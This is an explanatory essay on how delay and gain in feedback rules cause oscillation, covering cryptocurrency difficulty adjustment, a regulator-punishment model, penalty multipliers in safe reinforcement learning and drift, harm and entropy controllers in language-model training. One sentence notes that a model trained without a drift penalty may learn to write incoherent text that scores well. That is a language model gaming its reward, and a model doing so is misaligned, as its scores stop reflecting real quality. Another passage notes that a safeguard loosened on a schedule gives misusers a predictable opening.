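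Little data is available from after the change. A thread on the Bitcoin Cash Research forum, *ASERT* (2021), covers about 14,300 blocks up to 23 February 2021, close to the scheduled number. One chart showed "a bit of improvement" in the steadiness of the difficulty, and the weekly figures looked smoother. Users still complained of blocks that took an hour or longer, but chance alone should produce such a gap about once every three days, so the complaints aren't evidence against the rule. The daily swing has probably stopped, but nobody seems to have confirmed this by repeating the hour-by-hour analysis on newer blocks.

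### A regulator that punishes late

In Itkin's model, people choose between conforming and what the paper calls radical behavior, which benefits them but can bring punishment. The regulator knows only how common radical behavior was some time ago. If x is the radical share of the population, it changes according to

x′(t) = x(t) · (1 − x(t)) · [a − C · p(x(t − Δ))]

Here a is the net benefit of radical behavior, C the cost of punishment, p the probability of punishment and Δ the delay. When the benefit exceeds the expected punishment, the share grows. The probability follows an S-shaped curve:

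p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − c)))

It reaches 50 percent at the threshold c. The *sharpness* k determines how abruptly the regulator goes from tolerance to punishment as the share crosses that threshold.

In the worked example, a = 2, C = 7, k = 10 and c = 0.72. The share stops changing when the expected punishment equals the benefit, which requires a probability of 2/7, or about 29 percent. This happens at a radical share x* of about 0.63. Near that point the shower's limit of π/2 applies, so the critical delay is

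Δ_c = π / [2 · k · a · x* · (1 − x*) · (1 − a/C)] ≈ 0.47

The unit is the model's own, and nothing in the paper converts it into days.

A sharper response shortens the critical delay, because the same small rise in radical behavior causes a larger rise in punishment, which continues after people have changed their behavior. With the other values unchanged, the critical delay is about 0.88 at a sharpness of 5 and 0.25 at a sharpness of 20.

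Itkin proves that past the critical delay, the swings begin small and settle into a regular cycle instead of growing forever. The cycle gets larger as the delay increases. Numerical solutions of the equation are consistent with this.

### Fixed, reactive and learning agents

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities. At each of 500 steps, every agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behavior. More radical choices brought larger rewards but larger penalties if the regulator punished them. The regulator acted on an alarm signal that measured the population's average activity a certain number of steps earlier, with more weight on agents who were easier to detect. Itkin ran each setting 50 times with different random seeds.

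A run counted as "runaway" if the radical share exceeded 40 percent at any point in its second half. Itkin uses the word for large, bounded swings rather than a population out of control, and the average radical share over that half never exceeded 30 percent in these runs.

The first experiments used learning agents that kept a running estimate of each choice's reward in each of 36 situations. At a sharpness of 20, the proportion of runaway runs rose from 10 percent with no delay to 30 percent at a delay of 6 steps, 56 percent at 14 and 72 percent at 30. With the delay fixed at 15 steps, the proportion rose from 16 percent at a sharpness of 3 to 64 percent at a sharpness of 40. It climbed from 28 to 52 percent between sharpness 7 and 10, then leveled off at or slightly above 60 percent.

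Even without delay, at a sharpness of 20, only 46 percent of runs with learning agents were stable, and 44 percent swung without reaching the runaway level. Part of the instability therefore came from the way the agents learned and experimented. The increase in runaway runs with delay is still too large to be chance, since the 95 percent intervals for their share were 4 to 21 percent with no delay and 58 to 83 percent with a delay of 30 steps.

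The next experiment compared three kinds of agents at a sharpness of 10. Fixed agents chose at random with constant probabilities, whatever the regulator did. Reactive agents followed a simple threshold rule based on the old alarm signal, their neighbors' behavior and recent punishment, but had no longer-term memory. The table shows the percentage of runaway runs.

| Delay (steps) | Fixed | Reactive | Learning |
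|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 80 | 18 |
| 8 | 0 | 96 | 32 |
| 14 | 0 | 96 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 96 | 66 |

The reactive agents provide the clearest evidence that delay causes the swings. Every run was stable without delay, 90 percent were stable at a delay of two steps, and 62 percent were runaway at three. When the alarm was low, the agents all became more radical at once. By the time the punishment arrived, the alarm was high, and they all retreated.

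The result for fixed agents was inevitable, because agents that ignore the regulator can't form a feedback loop with it, so the comparison between reactive and learning agents is more informative. Itkin concludes that learning partly protects against delay, because an agent that remembers past punishment is slower to exploit a quiet period. Reactive agents still did worse than learning agents when Itkin changed the runaway level or used a denser network, but the percentages shifted a good deal. At a delay of 20 steps, 64 percent of the reactive runs were runaway when the level was 50 percent, and all of them were when it was 30 percent.

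In an exploratory experiment, the regulator also learned. It could choose among six levels of force and was rewarded for less radical behavior and for using less force. With learning agents and a delay of six steps, the share of runaway runs fell from 32 percent under a fixed regulator to 20 percent under a learning one. Runs with smaller swings rose from 32 to 40 percent, and stable runs only from 36 to 40 percent. With 50 runs each, the difference in runaway runs could be due to chance. The learning regulator received the same delayed data as the fixed one, so at best it could learn to respond better to them.

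### Miners and simulated agents compared

Both cases suggest that a rule can remain stable with a longer lag when people respond to it less readily. Bitcoin has kept its two-week rule because most of its miners keep mining it, while the same rule would probably have ruined Bitcoin Cash. In the simulation, a delay of 20 steps had no effect with fixed agents but destabilized nearly every run with reactive ones. An agency that tests a rule on people who are not yet responding to it could therefore underestimate the swings the rule will cause.

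Simulated agents with a memory were steadier than those without, but Bitcoin Cash miners seem to have switched more as they became familiar with the emergency rule. One likely reason is that the miners could read the formula and see exactly when the difficulty would change, whereas Itkin's learning agents had only a rough idea of the old alarm level and could not plan for the regulator's next move. People who understand a rule may be more like the miners, so it would be risky to count on experience to make them steadier.

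Itkin's regulator is also meant to suppress a behavior, whereas Bitcoin Cash depended on its miners and its rule was meant only to keep their numbers steady. The miners broke no rule by switching. Bitcoin Cash's formula changes came three years apart, and prices moved in between, so the effect of delay is harder to isolate in its history than in the simulation.

Itkin recommends gradual responses over sharp thresholds. The sharpness experiment partly supports this, but at a delay of 15 steps, even the gentlest regulator had runaway swings in 16 percent of runs. Bitcoin Cash made its rule gentler and also removed the window that had given miners a daily opportunity. A company that loosens an AI safeguard whenever last month's reports of misuse are low might create a similar opportunity for anyone who notices the schedule. To estimate how much delay the safeguard could tolerate, the company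 would need to know how strongly misuse responds to the safeguard's setting, as Kawaguchi and Noda estimated for miners.

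## Penalty multipliers in safe reinforcement learning

Some programs that train AI systems use a feedback rule that raises a penalty while the system breaks a limit and lowers it while the system stays within the limit. Researchers can repeat a training run with different gains, which nobody can do with a fishery or a currency, so they can measure the effect of each gain more directly. But nearly all the systems in these experiments are simulated robots and vehicles, so any lesson for deployed AI products is still an analogy.

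In *reinforcement learning*, an agent (the program in training) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A simulated robot might earn reward by reaching a goal. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent also incurs a cost, for instance whenever it touches a hazard, and its average cost per attempt must not exceed a limit d.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual method turns the limit into a price. The agent maximizes

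reward − λ × (cost − d)

where λ is the penalty multiplier. If λ is too low, breaking the limit pays. If it is too high, the agent becomes so cautious that it earns little. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with 25 different fixed multipliers on each of eight tasks, and found that the best value depended heavily on the task and the limit. Most training programs therefore adjust the multiplier after each batch of attempts:

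new λ = max(0, λ + K × (cost − d))

The cost is the monitoring signal, the limit d is the target, and K is the gain. Except when it stops at zero, the multiplier is K times the running total of the cost's past deviations from d, so the update rule is integral control. For example, ten updates with the cost 5 above d add 50K to the multiplier.

The cost is measured immediately, from the agent's most recent attempts. But each update changes the agent's behavior only slightly, so that behavior, like the penalty multiplier, is the accumulated result of many small changes. Because the loop contains two accumulations, it can oscillate even without a delay.

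A rule without a running total could swing even more abruptly. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if the agent's behavior stays fixed, the exact multiplier is zero when the cost is below the limit and the maximum allowed when it is above.

### The multiplier as a spring

Stooke and colleagues start from an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988. Let x be a single number that the agent adjusts, f(x) the loss it tries to reduce (the opposite of reward), and g(x) the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. The agent moves x in the direction that reduces the loss plus the penalty, while the multiplier accumulates the violation at a rate α:

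x′ = −f′(x) − λ · g′(x)

λ′ = α · g(x)

Here x′ and λ′ are rates of change over time, while f′ and g′ are slopes. Differentiating the first equation with respect to time gives

x″ = −[f″(x) + λ · g″(x)] · x′ − λ′ · g′(x)

and replacing λ′ with α · g(x) gives

x″ + A · x′ + α · g(x) · g′(x) = 0, where A = f″(x) + λ · g″(x)

This is the equation of a spring with friction. Raising the multiplier's gain α makes the spring stiffer, and A, the combined curvature of the loss and the penalty, is the friction. Platt and Barr showed that the system settles at a point that satisfies the constraint if A is positive. With many parameters, A is a matrix and has to be positive definite. A neural network's loss can curve downward in places, so real training doesn't always meet this condition.

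In the simplest example, the cost is x itself, so g(x) = x − d, and A is constant:

x″ + A · x′ + α · (x − d) = 0

The damping ratio, ζ = A / (2√α), determines whether the cost oscillates. A cost that starts at rest never crosses the limit if the ratio is 1 or more. With A = 1 and α = 4, the ratio is 0.25. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost starts at 35, with reward and penalty momentarily in balance. The cost then falls to 20.6, rises to 27.0 and falls to 24.1 as the oscillations die out. The first overshoot is 44 percent of the starting deviation, from the standard formula e^(−πζ/√(1−ζ²)).

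Stooke and colleagues added a proportional term to the multiplier. In the example, a term of strength β simply adds to the friction:

x″ + (A + β) · x′ + α · (x − d) = 0

With β = 3, the damping ratio is 4 / (2 × 2) = 1, and the swing disappears. A lower gain would also remove it, but the cost would take longer to reach the limit.

| α | β | Damping ratio | Overshoot | Time until the deviation stays below a tenth of its starting size |
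|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 44% | 3.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | none | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | none | 7.8 |

Theorists usually assume a slow multiplier like the one in the last row. As Stooke and colleagues note, proofs that the ordinary update eventually finds a good agent require the multiplier to change more slowly than the agent does. The agent may therefore break the limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect.

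In the equation, the limit is a target that the cost has to hit exactly. In training, a cost below the limit is not a violation, and because the multiplier can't go below zero, only the pursuit of reward pushes the cost back up.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested their controller on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move around an arena and try to avoid hazards. They studied four tasks in detail. PointGoal1 uses a simple point-like robot, CarButton1 uses a wheeled robot, and DoggoGoal2 and DoggoButton1 use a four-legged robot with 12 joints.

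With the ordinary multiplier update, the cost in most Safety Gym environments either oscillated or overshot and settled slowly. On DoggoButton1 the oscillations lasted throughout training, with the multiplier and the cost a quarter of a cycle out of step. A proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200.

The researchers added up the violations during training and averaged four runs for each setting. The proportional term reduced this total on all four tasks as long as the integral gain was below 0.1. The researchers show the reductions in graphs and give no overall percentage. The proportional term also made the choice of integral gain less critical. On DoggoGoal2, most swings were no larger than the noise when the integral gain was above 0.0001, and reward stayed fairly high up to about 0.1, so a designer could choose from a thousandfold range.

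Raising the integral gain also made the swings smaller, even without a proportional term. These agents began with little or no penalty, and their costs rose through the limit as they pursued reward. A higher gain can reduce the overshoot in that situation, although it caused the overshoot in the example above. If the cost in the example passes the limit while rising by 1 per unit of time, it peaks 0.74 above the limit with α = 0.25 and 0.36 above it with α = 4. Adding the proportional term lowers the peak to 0.18.

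On DoggoButton1, a high integral gain of 0.1 removed the cost swings but made the penalty jump between its extremes, and the agent earned less reward. With an integral gain of 0.001 and a proportional term, the penalty stayed fairly steady and the agent could keep learning the task.

A derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. In another test, the researchers raised the limit during training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. With the derivative term, the cost rose more gradually towards the new limit and overshot it less. Of these experiments, this test is the closest to a regulator relaxing a rule, and it suggests that relaxing a limit can itself cause a violation.

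Stooke and colleagues warn, however, that derivative control "may be prone to instability". They smoothed the signal and compared each cost with the one 15 updates earlier to keep the derivative term from reacting to noise. The benchmark paper *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) also warns that too high a derivative gain can cause oscillation.

Even a well-chosen gain may not suit another task, because the right gain depends on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards become ten times larger, the penalty must also become ten times larger to have the same effect, so the old gain is ten times too low. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the penalty's influence to match the reward's. Training then looked almost the same when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller.

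### When the penalty outlasts the violation

A running total can become so large that the penalty stays high long after the violation has ended. For example, in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) required an agent to be safe with a probability of 99.9 percent, and each update added the shortfall to the total. An agent that is safe only half the time adds 0.499 per update, or about 5 in ten updates. But a perfectly safe agent exceeds the requirement by only 0.001, so the total falls by only that much per update. It would take almost 5,000 updates with perfect safety to remove what those ten updates added.

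Peng and colleagues saw this in a simulation of a car that had to follow another closely without getting too near. When they started with unsafe agents, the total rose sharply and the car soon became completely safe, but then stayed overcautious and earned little reward. They solved the problem by leaving errors above 0.2 out of the total, counting errors between 0.05 and 0.2 at 30 percent, and counting smaller ones in full. Under this rule, the proportional term alone has to reduce large violations. If it is too weak to bring the error below 0.2, the total never starts to grow.

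Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, replaced the total of past errors with an average that gives older errors less weight. On a Safety Gym task with a limit of 25, their agent met the limit and earned good reward, while an agent using an ordinary total often broke the limit. However, when violations stop, the average returns to zero and so does the penalty. If the agent needs a lasting penalty to behave safely, some violation should in theory remain.

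The total can also fall too far below zero. Suppose an agent stays 5 below its limit for 100 updates, and the rule adds up these negative deviations without stopping at zero. If the agent then starts exceeding the limit by 5, the total needs another 100 updates to get back to zero, and the agent isn't penalized in the meantime. The ordinary update avoids this by never letting the multiplier go below zero. *SPPID* (2026) instead adjusts the total using the difference between the calculated penalty and the applied one, which returns the total to zero while the constraint is inactive.

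*BCPPO* (2026) freezes the total whenever the penalty is at its maximum or minimum and the error would push it past that limit. The paper proves that the total can't grow during these periods, but notes that this doesn't prove that training as a whole will settle.

### Controllers from 2026

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the swings to the multiplier's lag behind an agent that keeps changing. The paper's controller uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering method that estimates the combined effect of outside influences on a system and compensates for it. Here it estimates how much of the recent change in cost is due to something other than the multiplier.

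The controller also tightens the limit gradually. Suppose an agent's cost starts steady at 65 and the limit is 25. With a tightening speed in the middle of the range that worked best, the temporary target would be about 41 after 20 units of time and 29 after 40. This keeps the early gap between cost and target small, so the penalty doesn't jump at the start.

With constant gains, the formula reduces to proportional, integral and derivative terms measured from this moving target. The method is therefore closer to the earlier controller than its name suggests. It mainly adds the moving target and a procedure for choosing one of the gains during training.

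The researchers compared it with the ordinary update and with a PID controller like that of Stooke and colleagues, using four learning algorithms on two simulated driving tasks. The table shows how often, in percent, the agents exceeded the limit during training.

| Task and algorithm | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| CarPush, TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 |
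| CarPush, DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| CarPush, TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| RacecarGoal, DDPG | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| RacecarGoal, TD3 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC had the lowest rate in every row, though in the last two its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. Even in its best result, the agent exceeded the limit 29 percent of the time.

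The paper's headline figures are larger, with up to 74 percent fewer violations, 89 percent smaller violations and 67 percent lower costs. They match a single comparison with PID, on RacecarGoal with PPO, at the best of three values for one of the gains. At that value, the agent exceeded the limit 20 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for PID. Careful tuning evidently still matters, because the agent's figure rose to 33 percent when the gain was ten times higher and 70 percent when it was a hundred times higher.

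The moving target seems to account for much of the improvement. Without it, the violation rate in the same task rose from 33 to 65 percent. Tightening the limit faster also tended to increase violations, and the rate was 63 percent at the fastest speed tested with PPO. Tightening the limit gradually can therefore reduce violations overall, even though it allows some early ones.

Other researchers have returned to an older technique, which adds the squared violation to what the agent tries to minimize. Stooke and colleagues had noted that this damps oscillation much as a proportional term does, but with some mathematical complications. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that it made the multiplier steadier and brought agents within their limits faster. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement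 Learning* (2026) uses it in a setup where a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each situation. Having separate multipliers makes the oscillation worse.

Yu and colleagues abandoned the running total in November 2026. Their method, SDLA, calculates the multiplier afresh from each batch. It uses the average cost and a second average that gives more weight to the attempts with the best scores after the penalty. A quadratic term keeps the multiplier from jumping suddenly between zero and its maximum. If every attempt costs the same, the penalty begins when the cost passes half the limit, which gives the agent a safety margin.

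On Ant, a task where a four-legged robot must run without going too fast, the share of updates above the limit fell from 38.7 percent with the ordinary rule to 6.7 percent with SDLA. On Walker2d, a similar task with a two-legged robot, it fell from 41.7 to 13.0 percent. The average overshoot fell by 94 percent on Ant and 71 percent on Walker2d. Reward was almost the same on Ant and slightly higher on Walker2d.

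The multiplier moved ten to twelve times as far per update under SDLA, so steady behavior does not require a steady penalty. The margin isn't the whole explanation, because a version that always started the penalty at half the limit, but did not adjust to the current average cost, still exceeded the limit in 24.8 percent of updates on Ant.

Because SDLA gives up the running total, its formula guarantees only that the remaining violation will be below a certain bound, even in the simplified setting that its proof covers. In the SDLA paper's tests on HASARD, a benchmark of six video-game-like tasks at three levels of difficulty, SDLA's average cost was still within the limit in all 18 cases, and it earned more reward than any other method that met the limit. PID exceeded the limit in nine cases, but never by more than 5 percent. PID tries to hold the cost at the limit, so small misses on either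 side are expected, and a designer who can't accept overshoots could set the limit a little lower.

### Whether violations during training matter

A simulated robot that hits a hazard damages nothing, so one can argue that only the finished agent's behavior counts. By that standard, the case for better controllers is weaker. Across 2,480 training runs, Spoor and colleagues judged agents only by the last 5 percent of training and found that no method was consistently best. They tested eight tasks with two cost limits each. The average final cost was within the limit in 12 of these 16 cases with the ordinary update, nine with an added proportional term, and nine with a fixed multiplier.

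However, they tested only one setting of the controller, with no derivative term and a proportional gain of 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues had used gains of 0.25 and 1. The comparison shows that adding a term doesn't automatically help, but it is weak evidence about how a well-tuned controller would perform. Zhang and colleagues did find a difference in finished agents on Swimmer, another simulated robot task. With PPO, ADRC agents exceeded the limit 14 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for PID agents. With TRPO, the rates were 12 and 38 percent.

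If the cost is still oscillating when training ends, the finished agent's behavior also depends on when training stopped. It may exceed its cost limit, while an agent saved some updates later would be overcautious.

Some training can do real harm. Stooke and colleagues mention wear on a robot and damage to its surroundings, and Peng and colleagues say that an agent learning in the real world should become safe as early as possible. But Peng and colleagues first trained their own agent in a simulator. It then steered a real robot around a moving obstacle, even when the researchers used the obstacle to block its path. Where a good simulator exists, training in it is an obvious way to keep mistakes harmless.

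Controlling the swings matters most when no such simulator exists or when the rule keeps adjusting after deployment. If a company continually adjusted a safeguard on a live product, there would be no final 5 percent to judge it by, and users would experience every overshoot. None of these experiments tested that situation.

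## Controllers in language-model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models, the programs behind chatbots. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, an automatic scorer rates them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. During this process, feedback rules can regulate the following quantities:

- *Drift* is how far the model has moved from a *reference model*, usually a copy saved before training began. The standard measure is the KL divergence. A program takes texts that the trained model wrote, compares how probable they are under each model, and averages the logarithm of the ratio. A drift of 8 means that a typical text is about 3,000 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference model.
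- *Harmfulness* is the average score that a separate model, trained on human judgments, gives to the answers.
- *Variety* is how unpredictable the model's choice of each next word or word fragment is. The measure is entropy, which is zero if the model always makes the same choice and 0.69 if two choices are equally likely.

These rules act on real language models during training rather than after release. Most of the models in the experiments below have at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

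### Holding drift at a target

Without a drift penalty, a model may learn to write incoherent text that happens to score well. A fixed penalty restrains it, but researchers at OpenAI found that training runs with the same penalty sometimes ended with quite different amounts of drift, which made them hard to compare. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore let the penalty adjust itself in some experiments. The model maximizes

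reward − β × drift

and the rule updates β as follows:

error = (drift − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 8, a value they used in one experiment, and β starts at 0.1.

| Update | Measured drift | Error | Clipped error | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1020 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.1033 |
| 3 | 7.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1022 |

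By the third update the drift is below the target, but β is still higher than at the start. The logarithm of β is almost exactly a running total of the clipped errors. The rule therefore works as integral control, though Ziegler and colleagues call it a proportional controller, and it can overshoot like the penalty multipliers for robots.

The clipping is a change limit that keeps β from moving by more than 2 percent per update. At that pace, β takes 35 updates to double and 117 to grow tenfold. The runs that taught a writing style had about 1,950 batches, so if β changes once per batch, a tenfold correction takes 6 percent of the run. By analogy with tight caps on changes to fishing quotas, the clipping could make swings larger and slower.

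One experiment looks like a late correction. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) trained a model with and without an adaptive drift penalty. Without the penalty, the model earned a high reward but drifted very far. With it, the reward began to fall partway through training because, according to the paper, the model had already drifted so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. The comparison can't show whether the penalty came too late or was too strict.

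A fixed penalty coefficient can work if someone has time to search for the right value. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human ratings were poor with a coefficient of 0 or 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. But the right value may not carry over to another model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that computes rewards from how training changed a "teacher" model. The scale of those rewards differs between teachers in a way nobody can observe, so no single coefficient suits them all. The method's controller has no drift target and adjusts the drift penalty according to whether the average reward signal is positive or negative.

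### A multiplier for harmful answers

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the penalty multiplier from safe reinforcement learning to harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained one model to predict each judgment. The harmlessness model gives an answer a cost, which is positive if the answer is harmful and negative if it is harmless. The language model then maximizes helpfulness while keeping its average cost below a limit. The multiplier λ changes by the rule

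new ln λ = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

Adjusting the logarithm keeps λ positive but also makes the gain depend on λ. With α at 0.04, as in the second and third rounds of training, and an average cost 2 above the limit, λ takes about 114 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, but only 13 to rise from 1 to above 10. The cost's share of the total weight in training grows from 9 to 50 percent over the first rise and from 50 to 91 percent over the second. The rule would therefore respond slowly to new harm after a long safe period, when λ has become small. This follows from the formula and is not a measured result.

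Dai and colleagues plotted the multiplier λ and a moving average of the cost during the first round. They report that λ fell once the model met the limit, and that this kept the model from becoming more cautious than necessary. The formula guarantees that λ falls when the cost is below the limit, so the fall doesn't show whether the correction was well timed.

To compare the adaptive multiplier with fixed weights, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favored helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 or more favored harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but the adaptive multiplier still beat them, with GPT-4 as the judge. They tried no weight between 2 and 5, so a better fixed value may exist. In the robot experiments by Spoor and colleagues, by contrast, a fixed multiplier kept agents within their limits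 about as often as adaptive ones did.

Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers to test prompts fell from 53 to 2.5 percent. The multiplier was only part of the reason, because the researchers also collected new data before each round and added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous model. The monitoring signal also mattered, since harmlessness improved much less when they used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost.

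*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier rule for models that also handle images. Other researchers have changed the limit itself, because a limit on average cost lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists two later methods that replace the average. HC-RLHF requires the model to meet the limit with high statistical confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes going back to a fixed penalty.

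### Keeping answers varied

Training that rewards correct answers tends to reduce entropy, because successful answers become more probable. If entropy falls too low, the model stops trying alternatives and may keep using a poor method, while too much entropy makes the text noisy.

Developers can add a bonus for entropy, but a fixed bonus is hard to set. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a large bonus makes entropy rise rapidly and a small one has no effect. In an experiment in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), entropy under a fixed bonus was steady at first, then fluctuated drastically after step 200, while the model stopped improving. No feedback rule was adjusting the bonus, so entropy can swing during training without a controller causing it. The same paper proposes a bonus that changes only when entropy leaves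 a given range and always stays between a minimum and a maximum.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, use proportional and integral control instead of a bonus. Their rule calculates

α = 1 × (current deviation from target entropy) + 0.01 × (sum of past deviations)

and multiplies the weight of successful answers by 1 + α and that of failed ones by 1 − α. For efficiency, it applies this only to words the model already considers more than 95 percent likely. If entropy has been 0.05 too low for 100 updates, each term contributes about −0.05, so successes count 10 percent less and failures 10 percent more. Entropy then rises, because failed answers make the model's favorite choices less probable.

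The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, once with fresh answers and once with answers from a slightly older version of the model. They proved that with fresh answers, the proportional term alone brings entropy to the target. With older answers, the proportional term left a lasting error, and entropy stayed at the target only when the integral term was added. Average accuracy with older answers was 49.3 percent without entropy control, 52.2 percent with the proportional term and 54.7 percent with both terms. The older answers evidently did harm by pushing entropy steadily to one side rather than by causing swings.

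Fresh answers gave better results overall, with 55.2 percent accuracy without control and 58.7 percent with both terms. Some rival methods designed for older answers made entropy rise uncontrollably when the answers were fresh. Yang and colleagues concede that their controller may add little where entropy is already stable, and that someone still has to choose the target by hand.

*Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) bases its entropy target on the model's initial entropy. With the same settings, its adaptive bonus also worked on different training data and another model. The evidence therefore favors adaptive rules for entropy, but it comes mostly from papers that propose such rules. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* notes that a constant bonus is often enough for robots and games.

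Some training schedules make entropy swing deliberately. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes one that lets entropy fall, raises it before it collapses, and then lowers it so that the model settles. The rule switches between raising and lowering modes at two thresholds, so it has hysteresis. Anyone looking for unwanted oscillation in a training record would need to know whether the run used such a schedule.

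### How strongly a threshold can respond

Few papers on these controllers calculate how strong a response is safe. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-Synergy*, do so for a rule that saves computing time. They train a model that interprets and generates images. A program scores each image when it is about a fifth finished, and the model completes only those that score above a threshold T. The rule adjusts T to keep the pass rate at 25 percent:

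new T = T^(1 + μ × (pass rate − 0.25))

If too many images pass, the exponent is above 1 and the threshold rises. The full rule also changes its response when the recent trend conflicts with the error, but the stability calculation leaves this out.

Let T* be the threshold that gives the right pass rate, x the difference between ln T and ln T*, and f the density of scores near T*. Shen and colleagues find that, for small deviations,

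x(next) = (1 − μ · f · T*) · x(now)

The deviation dies out if μ is positive and below 2 / (f · T*). The gain here is μ · f · T*, so this limit matches the one in the step-by-step model with no delay, where swings stop dying out at a gain of 2.

The published gain, however, omits a factor of ln T*. The rule multiplies ln T by the exponent, so the gain should be μ · f · T* · ln T*. The limit of 2 on the gain still holds, but the safe range for μ changes. If f · T* is 1 and T* is 10, for example, μ has to stay below 0.87 rather than 2. The researchers' setting of 0.12 would be safe either way. For a threshold below 1, the rule fails at any positive μ, because a higher exponent then lowers the threshold instead of raising it.

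The calculation also assumes that the pass rate is current. If it were one update old, the limit on the gain would be 1 instead of 2.

### Where the delay comes from

In language-model training, the feedback signal often comes from an older version of the model. Generating answers takes a lot of computing time, so developers may generate them on some machines while others update the model. By the time an answer is used in an update, the model has changed. Reusing answers has the same effect on a smaller scale. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch, so the later passes used answers from a slightly older model.

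The moving average that Dai and colleagues used to estimate the cost also adds delay. If each new batch had a weight of 10 percent, for instance, the data would be nine updates old on average.

Safety tests that need people are slower still. In Safe RLHF, researchers red-teamed the model only before the second and third rounds, searching for prompts that made it respond unsafely. A weakness that appeared early in a round could therefore go unnoticed until the next one, even though the multiplier was adjusting throughout.

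A reward model can also become outdated. It learns from human judgments of a particular model's answers, and its scores become less reliable as the language model starts to write differently. Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on answers from the original model with one that they retrained 19 times during the run. On a task of summarizing online posts, people preferred the summaries produced with the retrained reward model 71 percent of the time. On two simpler tasks of writing in a given style, retraining made almost no difference.

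Training also paused whenever the labelers fell behind schedule, and resumed once enough new judgments had arrived. But the schedule called for more judgments early in the run than late. If the judgments were divided into 20 equal parts for retraining, the first retraining came after about 2.5 percent of the run and the last with about 22 percent still to go, so the reward model was most out of date near the end.

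### What late feedback costs

*FSPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most direct test of delay. At each of eight intervals, its controller reads measurements such as reward, drift, entropy and the reliability of the automatic checker, then selects a conservative, balanced or exploratory package of training settings. The packages differ in the drift penalty, the randomness of the answers and the number of checks, among other things.

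The researchers first varied the feedback in a simulation of training. *Delayed* feedback came from the previous interval. *Frozen* feedback repeated the first reading throughout. *Shuffled* feedback came from another simulated case at the same stage and under similar conditions. An interval counted as a violation and contributed no progress if drift was too high for the chosen settings or the checker was too unreliable. The table shows how each type differed from timely feedback, with progress in the simulation's own units and violations in percentage points.

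| Feedback | Progress, familiar conditions | Progress, changed conditions | Violations, familiar conditions | Violations, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed by one interval | −0.14 | −0.20 | +2.6 | +3.9 |
| Frozen | −0.25 | −0.33 | +3.7 | +5.7 |
| Shuffled | −0.29 | −0.37 | +4.4 | +7.0 |

Delaying the readings by one interval reduced progress by more than half as much as never updating them. The simulation carries over 82 percent of the drift from one interval to the next, so an old reading is still a fair guide. With less carryover, the delay could easily have done more harm. Shuffled feedback did the most damage, which suggests that a controller does better with an old reading of the right system than with a recent reading of a different one.

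Hu and colleagues then trained a real language model with 3 billion parameters to repair badly structured data. Every method had the same limits on training text, update steps and computing time. The failure rate is the share of intervals with problems such as excessive drift or a checker that stopped responding.

| Method | Accuracy, similar tasks | Accuracy, different tasks | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
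| Best fixed package | 60.1% | 52.4% | 6.1% |
| Adaptive drift penalty only | 61.9% | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| Full controller, frozen feedback | 62.8% | 55.0% | 4.3% |
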